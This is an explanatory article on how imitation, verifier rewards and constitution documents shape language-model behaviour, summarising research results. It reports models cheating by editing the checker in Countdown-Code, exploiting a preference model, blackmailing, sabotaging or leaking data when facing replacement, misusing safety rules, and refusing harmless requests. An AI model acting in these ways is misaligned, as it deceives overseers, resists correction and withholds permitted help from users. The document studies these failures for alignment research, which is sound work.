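Developers often train a model to imitate examples first and then reward it only for correct results. This reward does not directly depend on the language the model reasons in, the size of its edits or whether it refuses harmful requests. By the covariance rule, such habits should persist unless answers without them are correct more often. They can also change on prompts that the verifier never scores, because the same weights produce every answer.

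### The language of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

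R1's developers first trained it on thousands of demonstrations of readable reasoning, but this did not solve the problem of language mixing. In a test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same demonstrations increasingly mixed languages as reinforcement learning went on. Adding the language-consistency reward kept the language stable. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, and coding got slightly worse. The test used only the small model, so it doesn't show how the reward affected R1's performance.

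*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests why a correctness reward can undo this part of the demonstrations. During GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from R1, language mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25% to 100%. Among answers to the same problem, those that mixed languages earned higher rewards on average, so GRPO reinforced them. This doesn't establish that switching languages helped the model reason, since the mixed answers may have differed in other ways.

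DeepSeek's remedy for language mixing adds the share of words in the target language to the total reward, so it works only if mixed answers contain enough words from the wrong language. Suppose mixed answers are correct 5 percentage points more often, which raises their average reward by 0.05. If a tenth of their words are in the wrong language, they lose 0.1 and mixing becomes rarer, but if only 2% are, they lose 0.02 and mixing still becomes more common.

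To protect reasoning ability, the developers also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the language model to exploit flaws in the preference model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

### A reasoning habit that survived

A Greek company's experiment had the opposite result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 examples, mostly in Greek, half of which included written reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the models never reasoned in Greek, even on Greek questions. Afterward, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then trained the Alibaba model, a version of Qwen, with verifier rewards.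 After training with a reward for accuracy alone, 98.2% of its reasoning on Greek questions was still in Greek.

The starting frequencies may explain the difference from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The factor $p(1-p)$ from the covariance rule, where $p$ is a habit's frequency, is 0.02 for a habit present in 98% of answers and 0.19 for one present in 25%. GRPO squares this factor, so the same difference in advantage would change the Greek habit about 90 times more slowly. This explanation is incomplete because the two studies also used different models and training, and answers in other languages may have been no more accurate on the Greek questions.

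The model also learned faults from the Greek demonstrations, and reinforcement learning corrected some of them. The share of answers missing the final line requested in the prompt fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards changed little.

The Qwen model's failure to reason in the language it was told to use was harder to repair. An early version, trained to reason only in Greek, wrote Greek in all 1,000 cases when told to reason in English. The later version, trained to match the language of the question, obeyed the instruction 44.8% of the time. Rewarding the model for obeying raised this to 53.9%, short of the target the researchers had set before training.

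Training with a verifier can also remove a habit that helps on some problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math models, which at first solved some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in words. During verifier training they switched almost entirely to words. Results improved on two competition-style benchmarks, where words had been more accurate from the start, but got worse on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems where code had been more accurate. The paper hypothesizes that the switch caused both effects.

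### What one verifier leaves for the next to reward

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (August 2026), Wei, Su and colleagues examined how training on one verifier affects later training on another. They used two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and two rewards. One reward checked the final answers to 7,500 mathematics problems, and the other checked whether a response met every explicit constraint in its prompt, such as a required length or format.

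Mathematics training raised the first model's average success rate on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following with checkable constraints, by 6.5 percentage points. But the share of prompts for which it produced at least one compliant answer in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The second model and a second benchmark showed the same pattern. On many prompts where the model had sometimes succeeded, it now always succeeded or always failed.

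This matters for later training because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt gets the same reward. Wei and colleagues saw this most clearly when they trained on constraints first and mathematics second. At the switch, the model gave both right and wrong answers to 33.6% of the mathematics test problems, but twenty steps later the figure was 1.6%. The model now always solved 47.7% of the problems, so the training had worked, but it always failed on 50.8%, and problems like those would give further training almost nothing to reinforce.

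When the order was reversed and constraint training followed mathematics training, the model instead lost much of its new mathematical accuracy. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.12$ preserved most of that accuracy but gave the smallest gains in instruction following. Weaker penalties only delayed the decline.

Constraint training had led the models to state an answer to mathematics problems immediately instead of starting with a step-by-step derivation. To see whether demonstrations could prevent this, Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on solutions drawn from 50 correct mathematics responses, all of which opened with a derivation. After 70 steps of constraint training, the model answered directly only 3.3% of the time, but after 100 steps it did so every time. Stronger fine-tuning on the same demonstrations didn't make the effect last any longer.

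Much of the underlying ability survived, though. When the researchers forced the two constraint-trained models to begin with a derivation, both solved more problems within 32 attempts. Forcing a direct opening on the original models hurt one and had a neutral or positive effect on the other.

Wei and colleagues trained each configuration only once, which is a weakness because results can vary between runs. In the Greek study, three models that differed only in random seed had average accuracies ranging from 68.7% to 76.4%, although all three reasoned in Greek throughout. The main pattern in instruction following is more credible than any single number because it held across two models and two benchmarks.

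### Correct and compliant in the same answer

A model can get better at each task without giving more answers that are both correct and compliant. Wei and colleagues tested this with separate, longer-trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, sampling 16 answers to each of 290 prompts per benchmark. MathIF's constraints apply to the whole response, and ReasonIF's apply to the reasoning. The last column is the product of the first two percentages, the rate expected if correctness and compliance were unrelated.

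| Benchmark and training | Correct | Compliant | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, none | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| MathIF, mathematics reward | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| MathIF, constraint reward | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| ReasonIF, none | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| ReasonIF, mathematics reward | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| ReasonIF, constraint reward | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

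Wei and colleagues emphasise that the separate gains carried over only partly to the joint rate, the share of answers that are both correct and compliant. On MathIF, for instance, mathematics training raised correctness by 11.3 points but the joint rate by only 2.4. Most of this shortfall follows arithmetically from low compliance. If only a quarter of answers comply, a gain in correctness can raise the joint rate by only about a quarter as much, unless compliance improves too.

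The last two columns match closely. The largest gap is after constraint training on MathIF, where the observed rate is 1.4 points below the expected rate. There is therefore little sign that being correct makes an answer less likely to comply, but these are averages over prompts and could hide a conflict on particular prompts.

The constraint reward produced the larger gain in answers that were both correct and compliant on both benchmarks, because compliance was rarer than correctness at the start. Neither reward depended on an answer meeting both criteria, so neither specifically trained the model to combine them.

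### VARL: rewarding correct answers that resemble the demonstrations

If verifier training tends to wear away the demonstrations, developers can keep the demonstrations in the reward. *Right in the Right Way*, published in July 2026 by Damani, Puri, Shenfeld and Andreas at MIT, does this with a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward for an answer is

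$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. The second is the discriminator's estimate, based on the features that $\phi$ selects, of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A wrong answer therefore gets zero reward, even if it looks like a human wrote it.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair short Python programs, using 22,000 faulty programs with human fixes. Every prompt included an instruction not to rewrite everything from scratch, but the model learned to do so anyway when trained on test results alone. As in Shen's experiments, training overrode an instruction that didn't affect the reward. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, similar to verifier training, while keeping edits close in size to human ones. Imitation alone also produced small edits but hardly improved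 accuracy.

For stories, a language model replaced the verifier and judged whether a generated story was better than a human one. VARL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different, stronger judge. Training on the first judge's verdict alone produced a slightly higher win rate but narrowed the style. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

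The third test used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. Another language model produced the demonstrations, and 10% of them showed cheating. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained first on these demonstrations and then with rewards from the flawed check cheated more than 96% of the time. It did so with no KL penalty and with $\beta$ at 0.001 or 0.01. VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised genuine accuracy from 20% to 60%.

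The MIT team suggests that the penalty failed because it works token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. The log-odds formula gives a simpler explanation. On a puzzle the model can't solve, cheating gets a reward of 1 and an honest attempt gets 0. If the demonstrations favour honesty by 9 to 1, the penalty preserves that preference only when $1/\beta$ is below $\log 9$. This requires $\beta$ to be above about 0.46, which is 46 times the strongest penalty in the experiment.

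The discriminator works differently because its verdict changes as the model changes. For a feature $z$ with frequency $\rho(z)$ in the demonstrations and $\pi(z)$ in the model's answers, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D^*(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

If 10% of demonstrations cheat but 90% of the model's passing answers do, a cheating answer earns 0.1 and an honest one earns 0.9. During training, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back, which fits this account. But a perfect discriminator would stop discouraging cheating once it was no more common in the model's passing answers than in the demonstrations, so the formula doesn't explain a cheating rate as low as 1%.

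Multiplying the two scores gave much better results on the puzzles than adding them. With addition, a cheating answer could still earn the verifier's point after the discriminator had detected it. On bug fixing, the two methods worked about equally well, probably because few answers there scored highly on one measure by failing the other.

VARL requires developers to choose which features the discriminator sees. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. Giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. The team warns that the method won't always prevent cheating, since it depends on demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

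### Whether verifier training preserves safety behaviour

Two papers appear to disagree about how training with verifier rewards affects a model's other trained behaviour. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) describes a "tax" that includes weaker instruction following and greater safety and privacy risks. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, November 2025) reports that training on mathematics and code improved reasoning while maintaining safety.

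Cho and colleagues tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, before and after training. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifier rewards and rose by about 25 points after training to imitate worked reasoning.

The average conceals a difference between models. The rates below combine the paper's results for the five datasets, weighted by their number of prompts.

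| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifier, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifier, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifier, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifier, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifier, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
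| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifier, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All of the average improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that already answered most of the prompts harmfully. The "Instruct" models are a better test of whether safety behaviour survives, because they had already been through assistant training. All three verifier-trained versions of these models were slightly more harmful than the originals. On BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five datasets, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. These losses are small compared with those from imitation.

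Cho and colleagues also derive how far safety can move. For the optimal policy on a given prompt, the change in the probability of a safe answer is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,\,e^{g/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{g/\beta}]}$$

where $g$ is the chance that a way of answering succeeds at the task, $s$ is the chance that it is safe, and the averages are over the reference model's answers. If success and safety are unrelated, nothing changes. But the training problems were in mathematics and code, so the reward never scored the answers to harmful prompts. The formula then predicts no change on those prompts, and the rises in the table probably came through shared parameters, which it leaves out.

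The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the relative stability either. In their own training, Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one, both too small to offset much of a reward of 1. The larger model's harmful answers rose more, even though its penalty was stronger. Early stopping, which they also used, may have done more to limit the change.

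Tu and colleagues rely on evidence from different models and harder tests than Cho and colleagues used. Their safety evidence comes from other groups' studies of large reasoning models, many of which faced automated attacks that could try repeatedly. They also argue that long written reasoning can expose private information. Cho and colleagues used plain requests with a single instruction to think step by step. A model could refuse those requests as reliably as before and still comply more often under repeated attack.

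Reasoning length also complicates Cho and colleagues' comparison with imitation. Both imitation-trained models learned from long worked solutions, so the increase in harm could come from imitation, from longer reasoning or from the content of the examples. Training two copies of a model to reason at the same length, one by imitation and one with a verifier, would help separate these explanations.

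Tu and colleagues cite other studies that found instruction following got worse when models produced long chains of reasoning, and one that found it improved when the reward itself checked constraints. Wei and colleagues' controlled results fall between these. Training on mathematics left average compliance almost unchanged on MathIF and ReasonIF and raised it on ordinary instructions, though fewer prompts had any compliant answer.

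Tu and colleagues themselves measured whether models declined to answer factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence matched its accuracy better. R1's training included demonstrations and preference rewards as well as verifiers, so the comparison can't isolate the verifier's effect.

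Results from the smaller models suggest that imitation can produce the same drop in abstention without a verifier. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's reasoning left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Neither was more accurate than the original on the questions all three attempted.

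## Constitution documents, demonstrations and a preference model at Anthropic

Anthropic intends its constitution for the Claude models to take precedence over every other source of guidance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and aim to keep all other training consistent with it. They also admit that Anthropic's training methods are imprecise, so another training signal can still override a rule in the constitution.

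Since Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic has trained its models on documents about the constitution as well as on demonstrations and rewards. Published experiments suggest that such documents can strongly affect what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations, but have much less effect when the demonstrations clearly contradict them.

### How a model learns rules from documents

A written rule doesn't produce a gradient by itself, but developers can train a model to predict documents about the rule. In synthetic document training, a language model writes many texts that discuss the rules, such as blog posts, academic papers and stories. Developers then train the new model on these texts with next-token prediction, as in pretraining. Researchers call this stage midtraining when it comes between pretraining and post-training. The texts are not formatted as conversations, so the model still needs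 demonstrations afterwards to learn to behave as an assistant.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure for producing constitution documents. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, divides each into subtypes (for example, a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI) and drafts several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites each draft with the constitution in its prompt. Some documents criticise the constitution, but any quotes from Claude in them must comply with it. The largest collection contained over 300 million tokens.

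The team also turned sets of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less than models trained on the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are already used to learning facts from documents in pretraining, while conversations may teach the model that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about its values.

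### Identical demonstrations, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that documents can change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. They wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason was affordability, and in the other it was a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing the cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

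The cheese conversations fitted both specifications, so nothing in them opposed either set of documents. An idealised calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model is unsure whether to follow policy $a$ or policy $b$, and the documents determine the initial odds. After demonstrations $d_1,\dots,d_n$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(a\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(b\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid a)}{P(d_i\mid b)}$$

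A demonstration that both policies would produce equally often has a factor of 1, so any number of them leaves the odds from the documents unchanged. But if those odds are 9 to 1 in favour of $a$, and each demonstration is four times as likely under $b$, two demonstrations are enough to put $b$ ahead. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly.

The documents could also have changed the models' values directly, without affecting what the models learned from the conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the experiment as closely as they could on six models. For each model and value, they calculated

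$$(T_{DC}-T_C)-(T_D-T_0)$$

where $T$ is how strongly the model expresses the value. The subscripts show whether it had trained on the documents ($D$), the cheese conversations ($C$), both or neither (0). The result is positive if the documents have more effect when the cheese conversations follow them. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. So documents can alter how a model interprets demonstrations, but not dependably at this scale.

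### Agentic tests, and rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also tested whether documents could prevent serious misconduct. In their tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Their specification for these tests explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgement. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, very different from the tests.

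| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves. With demonstrations alone, they again measured misconduct rates of 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and 14% for Qwen3-32B. With the documents as well, the rates were 3% and 11%, so the benefit of the documents is large for Qwen2.5-32B but uncertain for Qwen3-32B. Enough demonstrations can also make up for missing documents. When Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, demonstrations with reasoning eventually worked about as well alone as with the documents on Qwen3-32B, with misconduct near zero either way.

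Both models had already been through chat training. In a comment on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a team member explains that training on the documents normally comes before chat training, but they wanted to see whether the method could reduce misalignment in production models. Another commenter worries that a model that already has a concept of itself might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want it to display, and just act the part. The experiments don't test whether this happens.

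The same team compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added many specific subrules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct overall and also reduced what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the misuse rate was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%, respectively.

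This result supports Anthropic's earlier decision to explain its reasons in Claude's constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the previous version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one gives reasons that Claude can apply in situations no rule covers. But subrules also helped, so the experiment doesn't show that explicit rules are a poor way to guide a model.

### Why demonstrations of good conduct were not enough

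In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime at an average rate of 22%. To reduce this misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios, then kept only the transcripts in which a language model judged that the assistant hadn't taken the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

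The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be honest and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still refused the unethical option in every transcript they kept, but it now explained the ethical considerations more often.

| Demonstrations | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct | 15% |
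| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Part of the explanation may be that the supervised loss weights every token equally. In one of the original responses, the assistant mostly analyses the pressures of its job assessing damaged ships, and declines to sabotage a rival system only near the end. Most of the text the model learned to imitate therefore had little to do with the ethical choice. Responses that reason about ethics contain more tokens about that choice.

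The team also tried choosing transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This worked even worse than using the judge. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was not well calibrated on how an assistant should behave in these situations. That is plausible, because almost all of Anthropic's training data for helpfulness and harmlessness then came from ordinary chats without tools.

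If the preference model's scores were unrelated to misconduct, selecting the highest-scoring transcripts would have left misconduct as common as before, whereas the judge removed every case it flagged. If the preference model gave higher scores to effective pursuit of the assigned goal, its filter could have made misconduct more common in the demonstrations. The post reports no test of either possibility, so the calibration explanation remains the team's interpretation.

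In the most efficient demonstrations, the user faced the dilemma rather than the assistant. In one example, a cybersecurity architect asks whether automated defences for a power grid should have more freedom to act without human approval. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the starting rate. The constitution affected the result mainly by changing the demonstrations before training began, so the model didn't have to reconcile a written rule with weaker examples.

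Demonstrations can also teach a habit that developers did not intend. In a June 2026 research update, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes adapting these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. One set of examples showed the model asking for clarification when a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team found that documents often added to the benefit of demonstrations, though it spent weeks getting no positive results from the documents. Its early models could describe the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

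### Reinforcement learning that agreed with the constitution

At Anthropic, a large set of constitution documents and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, with only generic chat training afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether such improvements would last through reinforcement learning. They started with four versions of a model in Claude's small Haiku class:

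- The baseline had only generic fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- The second version trained on constitution documents before the same fine-tuning.
- The third trained on the documents and then on high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour.
- The fourth trained on the documents and then on answers to questions about its values and beliefs.

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality demonstrations persisted, and alignment continued to improve during training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects.

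The rewards in this test agreed with the constitution, since an answer that followed its guidance on avoiding harm would usually have earned more reward. Training therefore put little pressure on the model to unlearn what it had learned from the documents. The experiment shows that the benefit can survive further training in the same direction, but not that it would survive training that rewards breaking the constitution. To test that, the same four versions could be trained in environments where, for example, cheating earns more reward than honest work.

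Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such environments. They write that fully aligning an advanced model will also require a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

Results were worse when the rewards were unrelated to the documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a model similar in size to its o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts about AIs choosing well, another on texts about AIs choosing badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and question answering from demonstrations and verifier rewards, with no safety training.

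On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still scored in the expected order. But on most of the chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and on tests with agents all three models had similar averages. Verifier training can wear away earlier habits, and may have done so here. But the training also differed from Anthropic's. The documents described fictional AIs rather than a constitution for the model itself, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed them.

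### Documents against demonstrations that contradict them

Baines and colleagues directly tested documents against demonstrations that contradicted them. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews mainly by how little they have worked recently. The other described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. A control model read unrelated text.

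The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 demonstrations of assignments. In the first version, every demonstration was ambiguous because the charter and the profit rule selected the same crew. In the second, the researchers replaced 164 demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the two rules disagreed and the clerk followed the rule that conflicted with the model's documents. The table shows what GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, did in new cases where the rules disagreed. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

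| Documents | Demonstrations | Followed charter | Chose cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Unrelated | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Unrelated | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour charter | 38% | 46% |

With ambiguous demonstrations, the documents largely determined which rule the model followed. With 2% opposed demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents still followed the charter more often than the control, but only by 8 percentage points. In Baines and colleagues' full results, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than it followed the charter. Its preference had become much weaker but had not reversed, although they write that the preference reversed in both directions.

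The 2% figure understates the strength of the opposing evidence. Under the odds formula, the ambiguous demonstrations don't affect the choice between the two rules. Only the 164 replacements do, and all of them contradict the documents.

Increasing the charter documents from 190 million to a billion tokens raised charter-following under the 2% mixture only from 13% to 17%. The model could still recite the charter, and its answers about its preferences favored rules over profit about as often as those of the model trained only on ambiguous demonstrations.

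Some of the documents' influence came from the worked examples in them. In a smaller model, the usual charter documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65% after ambiguous demonstrations. When general descriptions replaced the worked examples, charter-following reached only 37%. A model trained on the usual documents is partly learning from demonstrations in another format, so the full increase doesn't show what a statement of rules can do by itself.

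Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, even though it did not contradict them. Baines and colleagues trained another model with GRPO on the ambiguous assignments, where every correct answer satisfied both rules. When the model answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only about 8 points over the control. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

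A second test used the agentic scenarios from Li and colleagues. For each demonstration that followed the specification, Baines and colleagues had Claude write a response that broke it, then replaced different shares of the demonstrations with these responses. At the smaller shares, most demonstrations still supported the specification, which makes this a better test of a small amount of bad data. On Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% raised misconduct from 6% to 31% with the documents, and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents kept misconduct lower but didn't make the model less sensitive to the opposed examples. At 20%, misconduct with the documents was 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only at 80%.

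Li and colleagues had run a similar test and found that misconduct rose much less as opposed demonstrations were added. But in that test, misconduct on Qwen2.5-32B was already about 50% with no opposed demonstrations, which left little room for an increase. Their main results gave 5% for the same condition, and both the released models and the new training runs match that lower figure. This makes the steeper increase more credible.

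Documents may be more useful when they tie harmful demonstrations to a limited context than when they oppose them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special mode, named by an invented word, in which AIs may behave badly. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice under a system prompt that placed it in this mode. Without the word in the prompt, the model's rate of misconduct on unrelated questions was 17%, against 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The improvement did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the training prompt could bring the bad behaviour back. An ordinary training prompt that openly asked for harmful advice worked at least as well without any documents.

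## Inconsistent behaviour from mixed examples and unclear rules

Baines and colleagues trained models on conflicting signals, and one model followed the charter in some new cases but chose the cheapest crew in others. A trained model's behaviour may not follow any single rule that a person could state, even though the model is mathematically one probability distribution. The behaviour may also vary by chance or with the wording of a prompt.

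### How opposed examples produce a split

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to match the frequencies in its examples. If some demonstrations for a kind of prompt contradict the user and the rest agree, a model that can't tell the two groups of prompts apart learns to contradict or agree at random, in the same proportions as the data.

If some feature of the prompt differs between the conflicting examples, a model can lower its loss by using it. Suppose the training data has 1,000 examples that contradict the user and 1,000 that agree, and 90% of the contradictions but only 10% of the agreements answer a prompt beginning with "Is". A model relying on that cue minimises its loss by contradicting the user on 90% of "Is" prompts and 10% of the others. The truth of the user's claim would be a better guide, but if the "Is" prompts contain all the false claims and no true ones, both cues give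 the same loss.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* describes an experiment designed to make a model split randomly between two behaviours. It used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. Half the demonstrations came from "Alice", who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and half from "Bob", who does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model imitated each of them about half the time.

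Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, so its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were identical. The setup is deliberately artificial, but it shows that a later reward can decide which policy the model uses on prompts that the reward never scores.

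### Chunky post-training

Real post-training data come in separate sets, each collected to teach one behaviour, such as refusing, correcting the user or writing code. Each set also has incidental features, such as formal vocabulary or a particular question format, and the model learns to use them to choose between behaviours. Murray, Qi and colleagues call this side effect "chunky post-training" in their February 2026 paper, *Chunky Post-Training*.

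In the researchers' best-known example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13. It answered that this was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. To find out what caused this, they reworded a similar question dozens of ways and asked each version 20 times.

| Prompt | Replies of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it accurate that 2+5=7? | 100% |
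| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

The paper reports no clear pattern in the wordings. Haiku also denied most other small sums, with some strange exceptions, such as when the two numbers were equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same fault, but less consistently. The paper doesn't trace the fault to Anthropic's training data, so chunky data are a plausible but unproven cause.

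### SURF and what its percentages mean

To find such failures systematically, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". Each round works as follows:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes from the list.
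2. The model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. The tool keeps the highest-scoring cases and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept cases that contain it.
4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to those weights, so the search concentrates on combinations that cause failures.

The team typically ran 15 searches in parallel until the scores stopped rising, which took 5 to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of the final 75 outputs that counted as failures.

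| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Contradicting a correct user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
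| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

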